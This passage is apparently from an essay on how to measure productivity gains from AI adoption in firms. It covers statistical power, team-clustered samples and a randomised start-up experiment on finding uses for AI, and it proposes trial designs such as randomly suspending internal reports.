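A typical company has far too few teams for this experiment. With ten teams in each group and the same variation in output, a pilot would need a true gain of about 12.5 percent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than any gain in the table of predictions. If the true gain were 3 percent, the pilot would probably find no clear effect. Any clear gain it did find would be overstated, because an estimate would have to be at least 9 percent, three times the true gain, to be distinguishable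 from chance.

The number of people in the experiment overstates how much information it provides, because colleagues share a manager, customers and busy periods, which makes their results similar. Suppose 1,000 people work in teams of ten, and 30 percent of the variation in their output comes from differences between teams. By J-PAL's formula for grouped samples, they provide as much information as 270 unconnected people.

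Even very large companies find it hard to learn from their own trials. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 advertising experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median range of uncertainty on the return was over 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, only ten of the experiments were large enough to detect any effect on customers. Only three could distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50 percent in two weeks. The post suggests the same difficulty may explain why many firms don't adopt good management practices, since a firm that can't measure the benefit has little reason to change.

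For the same reason, a firm of ordinary size could gain 1 or 2 percent from AI without its executives being able to tell. A trial that pools teams from many firms can detect gains too small for a single firm to detect.

Even a much larger pilot that relied on users' own estimates of time saved could not show whether that time was worth anything.

### The start-up experiment

The closest existing test is a field experiment with 515 young companies in a three-month start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) uses the experiment to study what it calls the mapping problem, which is finding out where in a firm's work AI creates value. Antoine Buteau's summary of the paper, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, reports that about half of the firms had launched a product and about a third had revenue.

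Every firm got access to leading AI models, about $25,000 in credits and software, and a three-hour technical class each week. A random draw put 255 firms in the treated group and 260 in the control group. The groups differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop, which covered general entrepreneurship for the control firms, such as how to define a customer, and how other companies had reorganised around AI for the treated firms. One case was a business that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, not just the typing.

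The treated firms found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control firms, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They did not want to hire more people, and they sought 39.5 percent less outside investment.

This is good evidence for part of the implementation explanation. Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so the difference came from knowing where to apply the tools. Paying customers and revenue are also downstream outcomes.

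The revenue figure needs more caution than the others, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose nine in ten firms in both groups earned $1,000, while the top tenth earned $20,000 in the control group and $46,000 in the treated group. Average revenue would be 1.9 times as high in the treated group, although most firms earned the same. Buteau's summary says that firms at all levels benefited, but with about 25 firms in each top tenth, a few lucky ones could change the average a lot. The study also relied partly on founders' self-reports, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns that ten weeks is too short to show whether the gains last.

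The experiment did not have a random half of the firms stop some of their existing reports and meetings, and a young start-up has few to stop. *v* should be highest for founders who spend their own money and have more ideas than time. Graeber expected pointless work in large organisations with little competition, and the experiment included none. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* presents the equal technical training as a strength, since it isolates the effect of the case studies, but the training also left the control group better prepared than an office that only buys licences.

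The workshops may also have raised *v*, because founders who learned to use AI for product development were choosing more valuable work, not just doing the old work faster. A trial in ordinary offices would have the same ambiguity, but the time log could help resolve it by showing whether trained teams moved into different tasks.

Interviews at established firms agree with the start-up results. Anthropic asked 58 American companies about nearly 300 uses of AI, and AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) reports that most of the uses that paid off forced people to reorganise their work. But Anthropic sells AI to these companies, and nobody assigned the reorganisations at random.

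### Evidence one firm can collect

A firm with too few teams usually has plenty of reports, customers or cases, and it can run a random draw on those.

Suppose a company stops a random 100 of its 200 recurring internal reports for a year, and nobody asks for 60 of them. Then nobody would miss about 60 percent of its reports, with a margin of about ten points either way. The test costs almost nothing and replaces opinions about how much reporting is pointless with a count. It won't show how much output would rise, and a report that nobody misses may still guard against a rare loss. eBay learned something similar when it turned off advertisements on searches for its own name. Traffic hardly changed, so the company stopped buying them and saved more than $50 million a year.

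A firm can also assign individual cases at random. The claims office from the earlier examples settles 800 claims a week, and could send half through an AI-assisted procedure and half through the old one. Handling times vary a great deal, so suppose the standard deviation is as large as the average. Detecting a 10 percent difference in average handling time would then take about 1,570 claims in each group, or about four weeks' work. Each clerk would have to use both procedures, so that the comparison isn't between fast and slow clerks.

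The online retailer in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) ran separate randomised experiments on several parts of its business, including a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. The same technical team built all the tools, and prices were the same in both groups. Some comparisons favoured AI, since shoppers in the chatbot's control group had no live help. Measuring sales avoids the problem of relying on minutes saved, but this kind of experiment can't show whether the extra sales were taken from a competitor.

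Firms that plan to train everyone can still train teams in random order. Teams waiting their turn then act as a comparison group for those already trained, much as the untrained agents did at the support centre. This requires nothing beyond keeping records, although with 20 teams it will detect only large effects.

Usage logs are the easiest evidence to collect. If most people opened the tool only twice last month, the firm has an implementation problem, though the work itself may also be a problem. If people use the tool every day and the log of freed time shows that they spend much of it making extra slides, more training is unlikely to help.

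### Objections to the design

Graeber would expect firms with a lot of pointless work not to volunteer. An executive whose standing depends on 25 consultants has no reason to let researchers cancel the consultants' reports, so the trial would mostly include organisations that waste little time. This seriously limits the trial, which could underestimate pointless work but would probably not exaggerate it. Governments can partly avoid the problem by requiring their own departments to take part. HMRC has already allocated Copilot licences at random.

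Managers at a participating firm could still protect their favourite reports by calling them legally necessary. But the exclusions and their legal reasons are written down, so someone outside the firm can check how many of those reasons are real. If managers exclude 60 percent of the list, the results apply only to the other 40 percent.

Supporters of the delay story may say that a year is too short for reorganisation to produce gains. Even so, if trained teams are building something valuable, the log should show them spending time on it early in the year, and their outcomes should improve between the third and the twelfth month. If neither happens, a longer wait becomes harder to justify. If output dips and then starts to recover, the researchers should extend the trial.

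AI tools will also improve during the year. Every team gets each new version at the same time, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the measured gain will be an average over several versions. Procedures designed around an early version may become a hindrance, for example if staff keep checking for errors that the tool no longer makes. The trainers should therefore return halfway through.

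A harder objection is that some offices, such as a department that advises ministers, produce results nobody can count. Independent judges could compare advice from different teams without knowing which trial group wrote it. Their scores would vary more than a count of processed claims, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of teams needed. The trial would probably have to leave out some of this work, which is also where it is hardest to check whether work is pointless or has hidden gains. We could then infer little about the omitted work from offices whose results can be counted.

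Detecting the 3-point interaction takes 1,400 teams, or about 14,000 people. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in its 2024 trial. A programme of that size would have been large enough for this experiment, given random allocation by team, a list of suspended reports and a year of records.
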